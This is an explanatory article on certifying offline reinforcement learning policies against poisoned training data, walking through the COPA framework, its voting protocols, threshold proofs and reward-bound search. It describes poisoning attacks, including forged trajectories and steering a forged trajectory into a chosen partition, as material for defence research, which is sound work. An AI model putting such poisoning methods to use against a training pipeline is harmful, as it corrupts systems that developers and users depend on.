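# Comparing offline reinforcement learning algorithms by certified robustness to poisoned data

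## Offline reinforcement learning, poisoned data and certificates

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making policy from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, with no further interaction with the environment. An attacker who can alter some of those trajectories can therefore alter the policy. Such an attack is called data poisoning. A robustness certificate is a proof that a trained policy keeps some property, such as the action it takes in a given situation, under every alteration of the data up to a stated size. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) presented the first framework that computes such certificates for general offline reinforcement learning. The paper uses it to compare learning algorithms and ways of combining policies across three environments, and the results are on an online leaderboard.

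### The learning problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one time step at a time. In the Atari game Freeway, for example, the agent controls a chicken that has to cross a busy road. The *state* is the information the agent has at that time step, here the picture on the screen. The *action* is its choice to move forward, move back or wait. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*, which in Freeway is one when the chicken reaches the far side and zero otherwise. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

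Suppose the road is three steps wide and the policy plays forward, wait, forward, forward, waiting at the second step for a lorry to pass. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*. Its *cumulative reward* J is 1, and the *horizon* H, the number of time steps, is 4. In general, J(π) is the expected sum of the rewards rₜ over t = 0, …, H − 1, where the expectation is over any randomness in the starting state and the environment's responses. Many algorithms multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so that distant rewards count for less.

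An online agent alternates between acting and learning. If it overrates an action, it tries the action, gets a poor reward and corrects itself. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the offline case, in which a behaviour policy, possibly unknown, collects the data once, and the learned policy is trained without interacting with the environment and deployed only after training ends. This is appealing in robotics, healthcare and driving, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. However, *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, 2019) notes that when the learned policy departs from the behaviour policy, the reward is unknown.

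The same lack of feedback makes poisoning worse. An attacker could add trajectories to the Freeway data in which waiting at the kerb earns a point and stepping forward earns nothing. An online agent would soon discover that these rewards are wrong, but an offline agent cannot correct malicious data through interaction, as *CS-GBA* (2026) notes. The attacker doesn't need privileged access either. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) considers open data sharing, where anyone can contribute experience and developers train on it to cut costs. In the paper's main result, changes of 5% in magnitude to 1% of the dataset reduced the trained agent's performance by 90%.

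### DQN, QR-DQN and C51

The three algorithms that Wu and colleagues compare all descend from Q-learning. The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the discounted cumulative reward to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. The best attainable Q-values, Q*, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ ranges over the actions available in s′. DQN (Deep Q-Network) estimates Q with a convolutional neural network. Training samples recorded transitions (state, action, reward, next state) and adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the two sides of the equation. The trained policy takes the action with the highest Q-value.

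A Q-value is the mean return, so it doesn't show how much the return varies. If waiting always earns one point, while running earns two points half the time and none the other half, both actions have a Q-value of one. QR-DQN (Quantile Regression DQN) and C51 estimate the whole distribution of the return. C51 fixes the possible values in advance, 51 of them in the original design, and learns a probability for each. QR-DQN gives each of K values a probability of 1/K and learns the values. Both algorithms average the distribution into a Q-value when they choose an action, so they rate waiting and running equally, as DQN does. Since they choose actions the same way as DQN, any greater robustness to poisoning must come from how training shapes their estimates.

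None of these three algorithms accounts for actions missing from the data. That can work when the data are plentiful and varied. Agarwal and colleagues trained QR-DQN offline on the complete play records of DQN agents, with 50 million transitions per agent and game, and it beat the fully trained online DQN in 45 of 60 Atari games. On narrower data, researchers usually use a conservative method. CQL (Conservative Q-Learning) lowers the Q-values of actions that the data do not support, and IQL (Implicit Q-Learning) fits its values without evaluating actions outside the data.

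Zhou and colleagues use a ratio from earlier theory to measure the problem that these methods address. For each state-action pair in the data, the ratio is the pair's frequency under the learned policy divided by its frequency in the data, and C is the largest such ratio. A standard upper bound on the error in the Q-values grows in proportion to C. Over sequences of l steps, the corresponding ratio can reach C to the power l, so an attacker may do much harm by removing the few recorded passages that cover a rare manoeuvre. Zhou and colleagues rely on their attack experiments to show that the error itself grows, because a growing bound does not prove this.

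Conservative methods rarely appear in the certified comparisons. Wu and colleagues include neither CQL nor IQL. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) presents MuCD, a framework that obtains certificates by adding noise during training. It tests DQN and C51 on Atari games, and IQL on a single simulated running task.

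### What the attacker may change

In the threat model of Wu and colleagues, the attacker acts once, before training, and can insert whole trajectories, remove them, or replace them with arbitrary ones. The poisoning size |D ⊖ D′| is the number of trajectories that appear in either the clean dataset D or the poisoned dataset D′ but not in both. An insertion or a removal therefore counts as 1, and a replacement counts as 2 because it removes one trajectory and adds another.

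Papers count poisoning size differently. Liu and colleagues count any alteration as one change, so replacing ten trajectories gives a poisoning size of 10 in MuCD but 20 in COPA, where each replacement counts as two. They also consider an attacker who edits individual transitions after collection, and for that case they count transitions.

The threat model assumes that the trained policy then runs in a clean environment. This excludes test-time attacks, in which the adversary tampers with what the agent observes while it acts instead of with the training data. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys both types of attack. The threat model also excludes attackers who can rewrite the training code. Within these limits, a guarantee that covers every dataset up to a given poisoning size holds however much the attacker knows and however clever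 the forged trajectories are.

### Certificates and attack tests

A trained policy's breaking point for a given property is the smallest poisoning size at which some attack destroys that property. There are far too many possible poisoned datasets to find it by testing them all. A certificate gives a lower bound. For example, a proof that the property survives all attacks up to size 12 means the breaking point is at least 13. If an attack succeeds with 40 changes, the breaking point is at most 40. A failed attack changes neither bound, because a better attack of the same size might have worked.

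A failed attack is more misleading for some algorithms than for others. Conservative methods such as CQL penalise data that lie far from the rest of the dataset, and *CS-GBA* reports that this neutralises crude poisoning. Its own attack targets the transitions that most affect value learning instead of choosing them at random. A ranking based only on the crude attacks would have placed CQL too high. Liu and colleagues give a more general version of this concern as their reason for certifying, which is that a motivated attacker can get around an ordinary defence, whereas a certified one has a worst-case guarantee.

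A ranking by certificates orders algorithms by how much robustness one method can prove for each, which may differ from the order of their actual robustness. For example, if algorithm X has a certificate of 12 and algorithm Y a certificate of 8, X's breaking point could be 13 and Y's could be 30. A low certificate may mean that the policy is fragile or that the proof method greatly underestimates its robustness.

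### Two criteria

In image classification, the natural property to certify is that the predicted label stays the same. A policy makes a sequence of choices and collects rewards, so Wu and colleagues define two criteria.

*Per-state action stability* means that the policy takes the same action in a given state whether or not the attacker has poisoned the data. Let π be the policy trained on D and π′ the policy that the same procedure produces from D′. The tolerable poisoning threshold Kₜ at time step t is a number for which a proof shows that

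π′(sₜ) = π(sₜ) for every D′ with |D ⊖ D′| ≤ Kₜ.

If a policy uses several recent states, that sequence replaces sₜ. The criterion is useful when a single action matters a great deal, such as braking for a pedestrian. Wu and colleagues summarise an episode by its stability ratio, the share of time steps whose threshold is at least K. If the four steps of the road crossing have thresholds 9, 0, 7 and 9, the stability ratio at K = 5 is 3/4.

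The second criterion concerns the *cumulative reward*. A reward lower bound L(K) is a number for which a proof shows that

J(π′) ≥ L(K) for every D′ with |D ⊖ D′| ≤ K.

Wu and colleagues compute this bound for deterministic environments with a fixed starting state. Liu and colleagues certify the expected cumulative reward, averaged over randomness in the environment and in training. Their guarantees on both criteria hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is 0.001 in their experiments.

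The two criteria are related, but neither can replace the other. In a deterministic environment, if every step of an episode has a threshold of at least K, the poisoned policy follows the clean trajectory exactly and L(K) equals the clean reward. If even one step has a lower threshold, this equality is no longer guaranteed. In the example, the step at which the chicken waits for the lorry has a threshold of 0, so the chicken is not guaranteed to get across even though the stability ratio is 3/4. Conversely, a changed action may not reduce the reward, as when the chicken pauses on an empty road with time to spare.

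Action stability figures mean little without the clean reward. In a road-crossing game, for example, a policy that always waits at the kerb, whatever its training data contain, has perfect action stability but never scores.

### What a comparison can vary

COPA splits the dataset into partitions, trains one subpolicy on each, and lets the subpolicies vote on the action. A comparison can therefore vary the learning algorithm (DQN, QR-DQN or C51), the aggregation protocol that turns votes into an action, the number of partitions (30, 50 or 100), and the environment (Freeway, the bat-and-ball game Breakout, or a driving simulator called Highway). The protocols are PARL, which counts votes on the current state, TPARL, which adds up votes over a fixed window of recent states, and DPARL, which chooses a new window at each step. Each certificate applies to one combination of all four, so we cannot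 tell from its value alone which of them produced it.

The number of partitions has the most mechanical effect. Under PARL, the threshold cannot exceed half the number of subpolicies, so even with the same learning algorithm and perfect agreement, thirty subpolicies reach at most 15 and a hundred reach at most 50. More partitions also leave less data for each subpolicy. The Freeway dataset has 121,892 trajectories, which gives each of thirty subpolicies about 4,060 and each of a hundred about 1,220. An algorithm that learns well from small samples could therefore outperform others as the number of partitions grows, and this advantage would look like robustness to poisoning.

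The effect of the protocol depends just as much on the environment. With DQN and 50 partitions, replacing PARL with TPARL over four states raises the average clean reward in Freeway from 10.95 to 11.65 but cuts it in Breakout from 60.25 to 14.95. In Freeway the right action is nearly always to go forward, so earlier votes are usually still correct. In Breakout the paddle has to keep changing direction, so earlier votes are often wrong for the current state. A study limited to games like Freeway would attribute to TPARL gains that are partly due to the games.

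An algorithm's name can cover several differences at once. Agarwal and colleagues report median scores on a scale where a random player gets 0% and the fully trained online DQN gets 100%. Trained offline, the original version of DQN scores 83.4% and QR-DQN scores 118.9%. QR-DQN differs from that version both in learning distributions and in using Adam, a newer optimizer (the procedure that updates the network's weights). DQN with Adam scores 111.9%, so the change of optimizer accounts for about four fifths of the gap. These are scores, not certificates, but the same problem applies to comparing certificates. Wu and colleagues trained their subpolicies with Agarwal and colleagues' code and a separate configuration file for each algorithm, so the effect of any other setting that differs between those files would be attributed to the algorithm.

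Wu and colleagues infer "intrinsic robustness properties" from the differences they find between algorithms and environments. They compare algorithms within the same protocol, partition number and environment, which rules out the more obvious confounders. But the algorithms may differ in something besides what they estimate, and the gap between the amount of poisoning the proof covers and the amount that would break the algorithm may not be the same for each.

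## Proofs of action stability from subpolicy votes

COPA certifies individual actions by counting subpolicy votes. If each poisoned trajectory can influence only one subpolicy, an attacker with twelve trajectories can change at most twelve votes, so an action with a large enough lead stays the same. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) used this idea to certify the labels that a group of classifiers gives to images. In COPA, Wu and colleagues replaced images with states and labels with actions, and added two voting rules that use the order of the states.

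### One trajectory, one subpolicy

The first step assigns every trajectory τ to one of u parts. A hash function h turns the trajectory into a whole number, and the remainder on division by u gives the part:

Dᵢ = { τ in D : h(τ) ≡ i (mod u) }

For the Atari games, h(τ) is the sum of all pixel values in the trajectory's frames. If that sum is 7,340,018 and u is 50, the trajectory goes to part 18. In Highway, where a state is a list of positions and velocities, h splits the 32-bit code of each number into two halves and adds up all the halves as integers.

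The choice of hash function hardly matters, as long as the hash value depends only on the trajectory. An insertion then changes only the part that receives the new trajectory, and a removal changes only the part that held the removed one. A replacement can change two parts, which is consistent with its poisoning size of 2. If a developer instead cut the data file into fifty consecutive blocks of equal size, inserting one trajectory at the top would push the last trajectory of each block into the next, and all fifty blocks would change. An attacker who knows the hash could adjust a few pixels so that a forged trajectory lands in any chosen part. The proof allows for this by assuming that K changes always affect K different parts.

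The second step trains one subpolicy on each part. The proof requires an unchanged part to yield the same subpolicy, which deep learning does not ensure by default. Training starts from random weights and draws random batches, so two runs on the same part can produce subpolicies that vote differently even without an attack. Levine and Feizi remove this randomness by sorting the samples in each part before training and fixing the random seed. They use the part's index as the seed because different seeds make the classifiers' outputs less correlated and the combined classifier more accurate.

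Preprocessing can also leak information between parts. The training code that Levine and Feizi started from normalised images with constants computed from the whole training set, so altering one image would have changed the input to every classifier. They instead computed the constants separately for each part. In offline reinforcement learning, rescaling rewards by their average over the whole dataset would break the proof in the same way.

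Wu and colleagues define training as a function that returns one policy for each dataset, which assumes that training is deterministic. They report the hash functions, configuration files and number of epochs for their experiments, but not the random seeds. If the seeds varied between runs, the thresholds would still summarise the votes correctly, but the proof would not cover a policy retrained on poisoned data.

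### The PARL threshold

PARL takes the action with the most votes in the current state, and a fixed order of the actions settles ties. Write nₐ for the number of votes for the winning action a, and call a subpolicy captured if the attacker has altered its part. In the worst case, a captured subpolicy that used to vote for a now votes for a rival a′. That takes one vote from a and gives one to a′, so the lead shrinks by 2. The action is therefore safe as long as twice the number of captured subpolicies does not exceed the lead, after an allowance for ties:

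K = ⌊ ( nₐ − max over a′ ≠ a of ( nₐ′ + 1[a′ < a] ) ) / 2 ⌋

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and 1[a′ < a] is 1 if a′ comes before a in the tie-break order and 0 otherwise.

If 32 of fifty subpolicies in the road-crossing game vote to go forward, 12 to wait and 6 to go back, forward leads by 20. Capturing ten forward voters and switching them to wait ties the two actions at 22. If forward comes first in the order, it wins the tie and the threshold is 10. If wait comes first, it wins the tie, so the calculation adds one to its count. The lead is then 32 − 13 = 19, and the threshold is half of that, rounded down to 9.

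The developer can apply this result to data that may already be poisoned, even without a clean dataset, because the theorem covers any pair of datasets. If the policy trained on the suspect data has a threshold of 10 in some state, and the suspect data differ from the clean data by at most 10 trajectories, then training on the clean data would have produced the same action in that state.

The stability ratio is pessimistic because each threshold applies to only one state. Levine and Feizi point out that an attacker may need a different poisoned training set for each image, and the same holds for time steps. If twenty steps of an episode each have a threshold of 3, none of them count as stable in the ratio at K = 4, even though there may be no single set of four changes that alters all twenty actions. In research on classifiers, guaranteeing robustness over many inputs at once is a separate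 problem, called collective robustness. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) lists Hash Bagging as a method that aims to improve it.

### Votes over several states

The threshold can be low in states where the choice of action matters. In Pong, for example, a wrong move as the ball reaches the paddle can lose the round. Wu and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if the subpolicies disagree there even though the best action is the same as in the preceding states. To fix this, they add the votes from those earlier states, where the subpolicies still agreed. This relies on temporal continuity, the tendency of good actions to stay the same from one step to the next.

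TPARL adds up the votes over the last W states, or over all states so far if there have been fewer than W, and takes the action with the most votes. DPARL uses the window length, up to a maximum, that gives the top action the largest average lead per state over the runner-up.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the three protocols with six subpolicies and two actions, where ties go to action 1. At time step 7, the agent has seen states s₀ to s₇. The subpolicies vote as follows, and the last column gives a quantity that TPARL needs for a window of seven states.

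| Subpolicy | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ | Largest possible cut in the lead, s₁ to s₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, π₁ and π₂ (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 + 7 − 0 = 14 |
| π₃ and π₄ (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 + 7 − 1 = 12 |
| π₅ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 + 7 − 4 = 6 |

PARL uses only the votes at s₇, which are tied 3 to 3. Action 1 wins the tie, but it would lose 2 to 4 if poisoning flipped one of its votes, so the threshold is 0.

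TPARL with W = 7 counts the votes from s₁ to s₇. The three unanimous subpolicies contribute 21 votes for action 1, π₃ and π₄ contribute 12, and π₅ contributes 3, which makes 36. Action 2 has the other 6, so the lead is 30. The attacker gains most from a captured subpolicy by making it vote for the rival in every state of the window. The lead then falls by

hᵢ = (votes of subpolicy i for a) + W − (votes of subpolicy i for a′).

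Capturing a unanimous subpolicy cuts action 1's lead by 14, because 7 votes move from action 1 to action 2. Capturing π₅ cuts the lead by only 6, because π₅ already votes for action 2 in four of the seven states. The threshold is the largest number of subpolicies whose combined cuts, counted from the largest down, do not exceed the lead. With more than two actions, Wu and colleagues compute this number for each rival action and take the lowest, and they subtract 1 from the lead when the rival would win a tie. Here two captures cut the lead of 30 by 28, and three would cut it by 42. The threshold is therefore 2, and after two captures action 1 still wins by 22 votes to 20.

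A simpler rule is to assume that every captured subpolicy reduces the lead by the full 2W votes. This gives the same answer here, since 30 / 14 rounds down to 2, but Wu and colleagues give a case where the detailed count does better. Three subpolicies vote over five states, and each votes for action 1 four times and then for action 2 once. The lead is 12 − 3 = 9. The simple rule subtracts 10 votes per capture and proves nothing, while the detailed count subtracts 8 and proves a threshold of 1.

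The gain from TPARL depends on the window length. For the same six subpolicies, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1 with windows of two to five states and 2 with windows of six to eight. Wu and colleagues use a window of four states in most of their certified comparisons, which would raise the threshold here from 0 to 1.

The example also assumes that action 1 is still right at s₇. Half of the subpolicies have switched to action 2. If they are right, as they might be in Breakout, TPARL keeps the wrong action and gives it a higher threshold than PARL does. The proof also takes the states in the window as given, so it assumes that the policy has reached s₇ by the same route.

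### A second target in DPARL

In the same example, DPARL may use up to eight states. The average lead is 0 on s₇ alone, about 4.3 over seven states and 4.5 over eight, so DPARL chooses the eight-state window. Action 1 leads there by 42 votes to 6, a margin of 36. If the window were fixed at eight states, the threshold would be 2. Changing the votes of a subpolicy that chose action 1 in all eight states can reduce the margin by 16, so changing two such subpolicies can reduce it by 32, which is less than 36.

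But the threshold under DPARL is only 1, because the attacker can also change which window DPARL uses. Suppose the attacker captures π₀ and π₁ and makes them vote for action 2 throughout. Over the eight-state window that DPARL used before the attack, action 1 still leads by 26 to 22, but its average lead has fallen to 0.5 votes per state. On s₇ alone, action 2 now leads by 5 to 1, an average lead of 4. DPARL therefore switches to the one-state window and takes action 2.

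One capture is not enough, because the eight-state window still has the larger average. The capture lowers the average lead of action 1 over the eight states from 4.5 to 2.5 and raises the lead of action 2 on s₇ from 0 to 2. Each captured unanimous subpolicy narrows the gap between the two windows by 4, and the gap starts at 4.5.

The DPARL certificate covers both kinds of attack by taking the smaller of two numbers. The first is the TPARL threshold for the current window. The second comes from calculating, for every other window length and every rival action, how many captures it would take for the rival's average lead in that other window to overtake the lead in the current one. DPARL picks the window in which the vote looks safest, but in this example it has less protection than a fixed window of the same length.

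### What tightness proves

Wu and colleagues prove that the thresholds for PARL and TPARL are tight, meaning that for a threshold of K, there is some learning algorithm and dataset for which poisoning K + 1 trajectories changes the action. For PARL, the proof selects K + 1 subpolicies that vote for the winning action and adds to each one's part of the data a forged trajectory in which the rival action earns an enormous reward in the current state. The learning algorithm memorises its data and picks the action that earned the most in the nearest recorded state, so one forged trajectory is enough to change a subpolicy's vote. For TPARL, each forged trajectory shows the rival action earning such a reward in every state in the window, and the attack starts with the most valuable subpolicies.

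DQN does not learn this way. With fifty parts, each Freeway subpolicy trains on about 2,440 trajectories, and one forged trajectory among them may change nothing. Tightness means that no calculation based on the votes alone can prove a higher threshold for every learning algorithm, so the breaking point of a particular DQN policy may be higher than K + 1.

Ranking algorithms by their certified thresholds can give a different order from ranking them by how many forged trajectories it takes to change their actions. Suppose the subpolicies of algorithm A split 40 to 10 in some state and those of algorithm B split 30 to 20, with the leading action winning ties. The thresholds are 15 and 5. If one forged trajectory can switch a subpolicy's vote in A but it takes ten in B, then 16 are enough to change A's action, while B's action survives any number below 60. Under PARL, a ranking by thresholds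 is a ranking by how strongly each algorithm's subpolicies agree after training on different data. Agreement may well go together with resistance to poisoning, but the proof does not show that it does.

For DPARL, Wu and colleagues prove a valid threshold but not a tight one, and they leave open whether a tight one can be computed efficiently. The proof overestimates the attacker in two places. It measures the rival action's lead over the action that was second before the attack, although the poisoned votes may have put a different action second and made the lead smaller. It also counts an attack as successful as soon as a window in which the rival wins has a larger average lead than the original window, although a third window, in which the original action still wins, might have a larger average lead than either.

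If the DPARL threshold is 5 and the TPARL threshold is 6, TPARL therefore does not necessarily withstand more captured subpolicies, since DPARL might withstand 7. Comparing algorithms within DPARL does not fully solve the problem. The slack depends on how the votes fall across actions and windows, so two algorithms whose policies withstand the same number of captures can receive different thresholds.

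### The ceiling of half the partitions

The PARL ceiling of u/2 follows from the formula, since the winner has at most u votes and the runner-up has at least 0. The ceiling also holds for TPARL and DPARL, because an attacker who controls more than half of the subpolicies can make them all vote for one rival action in every state, and that action then gets the most votes in every window. In the example with six subpolicies, the ceiling is 3.

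The policy that always waits at the kerb gets the highest thresholds possible for an action in its place in the tie-break order. With fifty subpolicies that all vote to wait, the threshold at every time step is 25 if waiting comes first in that order and 24 otherwise. TPARL and DPARL give the same result because the vote is unanimous in every window. A useful algorithm can also come close to these thresholds. In Freeway, most subpolicies will learn to go forward most of the time, so the thresholds will be high whichever algorithm trained them.

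Levine and Feizi avoid this problem by measuring certified accuracy, which counts an image only if the classifier labels it correctly and the label's threshold is at least the stated size. A classifier that labels every image a cat therefore scores no higher than the share of images that show cats. Offline reinforcement learning has no correct label for each state, so action stability has no equivalent safeguard.

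The image results also show that raising the ceiling on certified size lowers accuracy. On the image collection CIFAR-10, fifty parts gave an accuracy of 70.16% without poisoning, and half of the test images were classified correctly and certified against 9 insertions or removals. Using 250 parts raised the ceiling from 25 to 125, but accuracy fell to 55.65% and the certified size for half of the images fell to 5. With 1,000 parts, accuracy was 44.52%, so fewer than half of the images could be both correct and certified at any attack size. On MNIST, a much easier collection of handwritten digits, going from 1,200 parts to 3,000 raised the certified size for half of the images from 448 to 509 and lowered accuracy by about two and a half points. The best number of parts depends on how much data a single model needs for the task, and Levine and Feizi describe the choice as a trade-off between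 robustness and accuracy.

The ceiling also limits the share of the dataset that a threshold can cover. If each part holds m trajectories, the dataset holds u × m, so u/2 changes make up 1/(2m) of it. For Freeway with fifty parts, this is about 0.02%, in line with the largest share that Wu and colleagues report for the game. To cover 1% of a dataset of any size, each subpolicy would have to learn from fifty trajectories or fewer. Collecting more data does not help unless the developer also makes more parts, which helps only if the algorithm can still learn from each one.

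### Later refinements of the vote

The PARL threshold is Levine and Feizi's formula with its terms renamed. Research on classifiers has since improved on that formula in at least two ways.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, let the training sets overlap. Their method splits the data into kd small parts instead of k, copies each part to d of kd training sets, and trains a classifier on each set. Each classifier still trains on 1/k of the data on average, and each sample still reaches 1/k of the classifiers, but the proof can now account for which d classifiers a poisoned sample reaches. If some of them already vote for the rival class, the attacker gains less from controlling them. Certified accuracy rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on a traffic-sign dataset,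 while accuracy on clean data stayed the same.

The TPARL certificate is better than the simple rule for the same reason. In Finite Aggregation, the attacker's gain from one part is proportional to 1 plus the share of the d affected votes that go to the winner, minus the share that go to the rival. Dividing the TPARL quantity hᵢ by W gives the same expression, with the W votes of one subpolicy in place of the votes of d classifiers. TPARL gets its extra votes from neighbouring states, whereas Finite Aggregation has to train d times as many models to get them.

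In the second refinement, *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) argue that a simple majority vote wastes information because it ignores the scores each classifier gives to the classes it did not choose. They hold a second round between the two classes with the most votes, in which every classifier votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. They reported that applying this to a boosted version of Deep Partition Aggregation improved on the best earlier certificates by around 12% to 27%.

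Both groups developed these methods for classifiers, and COPA uses neither. Its parts do not overlap, and each subpolicy casts one vote per state. Liu and colleagues used differentially private training instead.

COPA's structure allows either method. A subpolicy trained with DQN, QR-DQN or C51 has a Q-value for every action, so it could take part in a run-off. In the earlier vote of 32, 12 and 6, the six subpolicies that voted to go back would choose between forward and wait, and if five of them chose forward, the lead would grow from 20 to 24. A proof would also have to cover attacks that change which two actions reach the second round, much as the DPARL proof has to cover attacks on the window. With only two actions, the run-off would repeat the first vote. Finite Aggregation would work with any of the three algorithms, but with d = 4 and each model trained on a fiftieth of the data, a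 developer would have to train 200 subpolicies instead of fifty.

Other classifier defences, such as Bagging, draw random subsets of the data and give guarantees that hold only with high probability. Wang and colleagues note that the chance of error then accumulates as the classifier handles more inputs. For a policy, this would happen within a single episode. If each decision has its own 0.1% chance of error, the expected number of errors over 1,000 steps is one. COPA's guarantees are based on vote counts and have no such chance of error.

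The room left for better votes depends partly on how efficiently the underlying algorithm learns from data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation and Finite Aggregation are already within a constant factor of the best possible robustness when they use the most data-efficient learning algorithm available. For classifiers, learning well from small samples would then be a large part of robustness to poisoning, and not just a confounder in the comparison. If the same holds for offline reinforcement learning, when an algorithm ranks higher because it learns better from small partitions, part of that advantage is real robustness. To measure how much, a study would have to report the performance of single subpolicies at each number of partitions, alongside the combined policy's thresholds.

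## Proofs of a reward bound by searching possible trajectories

The thresholds in the previous section apply to states that the policy visits when the training data is clean. Suppose poisoning makes the chicken in the road-crossing game step forward instead of waiting, which puts it in front of a lorry. That state has no threshold because the clean episode never reached it, and the subpolicies may disagree about what to do there. A bound on the cumulative reward must also cover such states.

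### When the whole episode stays the same

In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, the thresholds are enough as long as the poisoning size is no larger than the smallest of them along the clean trajectory. The poisoned policy then takes the clean action in s₀ and reaches the same s₁, where the threshold guarantees the clean action again, and so on to the last step. Therefore

L(K) = J(π) for every K ≤ min over t of Kₜ.

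This also holds for TPARL and DPARL, because the poisoned policy has the same recent states in its window at every step. The guarantees all hold together even if an attack targets several steps at once, because each threshold covers every dataset with up to that much poisoning.

The smallest threshold tends to be low in long episodes. If 95% of steps had a threshold of at least K and the weak steps, those below K, occurred independently, a 30-step episode would have a 21% chance of containing no weak step, and a 400-step episode about one chance in a billion. Weak steps probably cluster in practice, which makes these figures too pessimistic. Even so, a policy with a high stability ratio can be guaranteed to produce an unchanged episode only under very small attacks. Bounding the reward under larger attacks requires knowing where the changed actions lead.

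### The search step by step

Wu and colleagues prove a reward bound with an algorithm called COPA-SEARCH, which runs the environment along every trajectory that a poisoned policy might follow. They adapted it from a search in *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), which addresses attacks on what a trained agent observes. In each state, COPA-SEARCH needs a *possible action set* A(K), which contains every action that the policy could take there after an attack of size K.

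1. Start at K = 0 and run the policy to the end of the episode. Only the clean trajectory is possible, so its reward is the first bound.
2. In each state along the way, calculate the next poisoning size at which another action becomes possible. Put that action in a queue, together with the state, the size and the reward so far.
3. Raise K to the smallest size in the queue and take the new action in the stored state.
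4. From there, follow every action that is possible at this K, branching wherever there are several, and add further actions to the queue as in step 2.
5. When no entries of size K are left, the lowest total reward among the finished trajectories is L(K). Go back to step 3.

The possible trajectories form a tree whose leaves are the ends of episodes. The reward bound stays the same between consecutive poisoning sizes in the queue because the set of possible trajectories doesn't change. If the developer stops the search early, the bounds for the sizes already completed remain valid.

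When rewards are never negative, the search also stops exploring a branch once its accumulated reward reaches the lowest total found so far, since the branch can no longer lower the minimum. This shortcut would be wrong in Pong, where losing a point gives a reward of −1.

The published pseudocode records the bound for size K just before it explores the branch that opens at K. A developer who follows it literally would get a value that is valid only for smaller sizes. The main text describes the steps in the correct order.

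### A tree of three steps

This example uses an invented game with three steps and two actions, left and right. Ten subpolicies vote under PARL, and left wins ties. The table gives the votes in the states that matter up to a poisoning size of 4.

| Actions so far | Votes for left | Votes for right | Action without poisoning | Threshold | Other action possible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 3 | left | 2 | K = 3 |
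| left | 9 | 1 | left | 4 | K = 5 |
| left, left | 8 | 2 | left | 3 | K = 4 |
| right | 5 | 5 | left | 0 | K = 1 |
| right, left | 9 | 1 | left | 4 | K = 5 |
| right, right | 4 | 6 | right | 0 | K = 1 |

The clean policy goes left three times and collects 2 points per step, 6 in total. The thresholds on this trajectory are 2, 4 and 3, so the reward is guaranteed to stay at 6 for attacks up to size 2.

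At size 3 the policy may go right at the first step. It then reaches a state where the vote is tied, so a single capture can change the action. Three new trajectories become possible:

- right, left, left, with a total reward of 4
- right, right, right, with a total reward of 7
- right, right, left, with a total reward of 1

The bound falls from 6 to 1, although two of the three steps on the clean trajectory still have a threshold of at least 3. Most of the drop comes from states that the clean policy never visits.

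At size 4 the policy may also go left, left, right. That path collects 4 points before its last step, more than the current minimum of 1, so the search skips this branch and the bound stays at 1.

L(K) suits a comparison of algorithms because the comparison starts from clean data. A developer with suspect data instead needs the highest reward in the tree, not the lowest, to see how much the poisoning may have lowered the reward. The deployed policy earns 6, and the other trajectories show what the policy might have done if trained on other datasets, including the clean one. In the example, the highest reward at size 3 is 7, so an attack of that size can have lowered the reward by at most one point. To find this number, the search would have to run without the shortcut.

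### The possible action set for PARL

To make PARL choose action a in a given state, an attacker with K captures does best to make all of them vote for a, which then has up to nₐ + K votes. Every other action must end up with no more than that, or with at least one fewer if it wins ties against a. Each capture takes one vote away from one rival, so the attack can succeed only if the rivals' surplus votes add up to no more than K:

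A(K) = { a : sum over a′ ≠ a of max( nₐ′ − nₐ − K + 1[a′ < a], 0 ) ≤ K }

A simpler rule compares a only with the action that has the most votes. It admits a if the top action's margin over a is at most 2K votes, or at most 2K − 1 if the top action wins ties. This reuses the calculation behind the PARL threshold, but it leaves out the other actions.

Wu and colleagues give an example with 10 votes for the first action, 9 for the second and 1 for the third, where earlier actions win ties. At poisoning size 5, the first action leads the third by 9 votes. The simple rule allows a margin of up to 2 × 5 − 1 = 9, so it includes the third action. But the third action can reach only 6 votes, so for it to win, the first must lose 5 votes and the second 4, leaving each with 5. That takes 9 captures, and the attacker has only 5. The full rule therefore excludes the third action until the poisoning size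 reaches 7.

If the third action ended the episode with no reward, the simple rule would give a bound of zero at a poisoning size two smaller than it should. The rules give the same result when there are only two actions, but Freeway has three and Breakout has four.

### Larger sets and lower bounds

The search remains valid when A(K) contains actions that no attack could produce, because extra actions only add trajectories, which can't raise the minimum reward. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues rely on the same fact in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* for attacks on an agent's observations. However, L(K) may be far below the lowest reward an attacker could actually cause, and the gap depends on the aggregation protocol.

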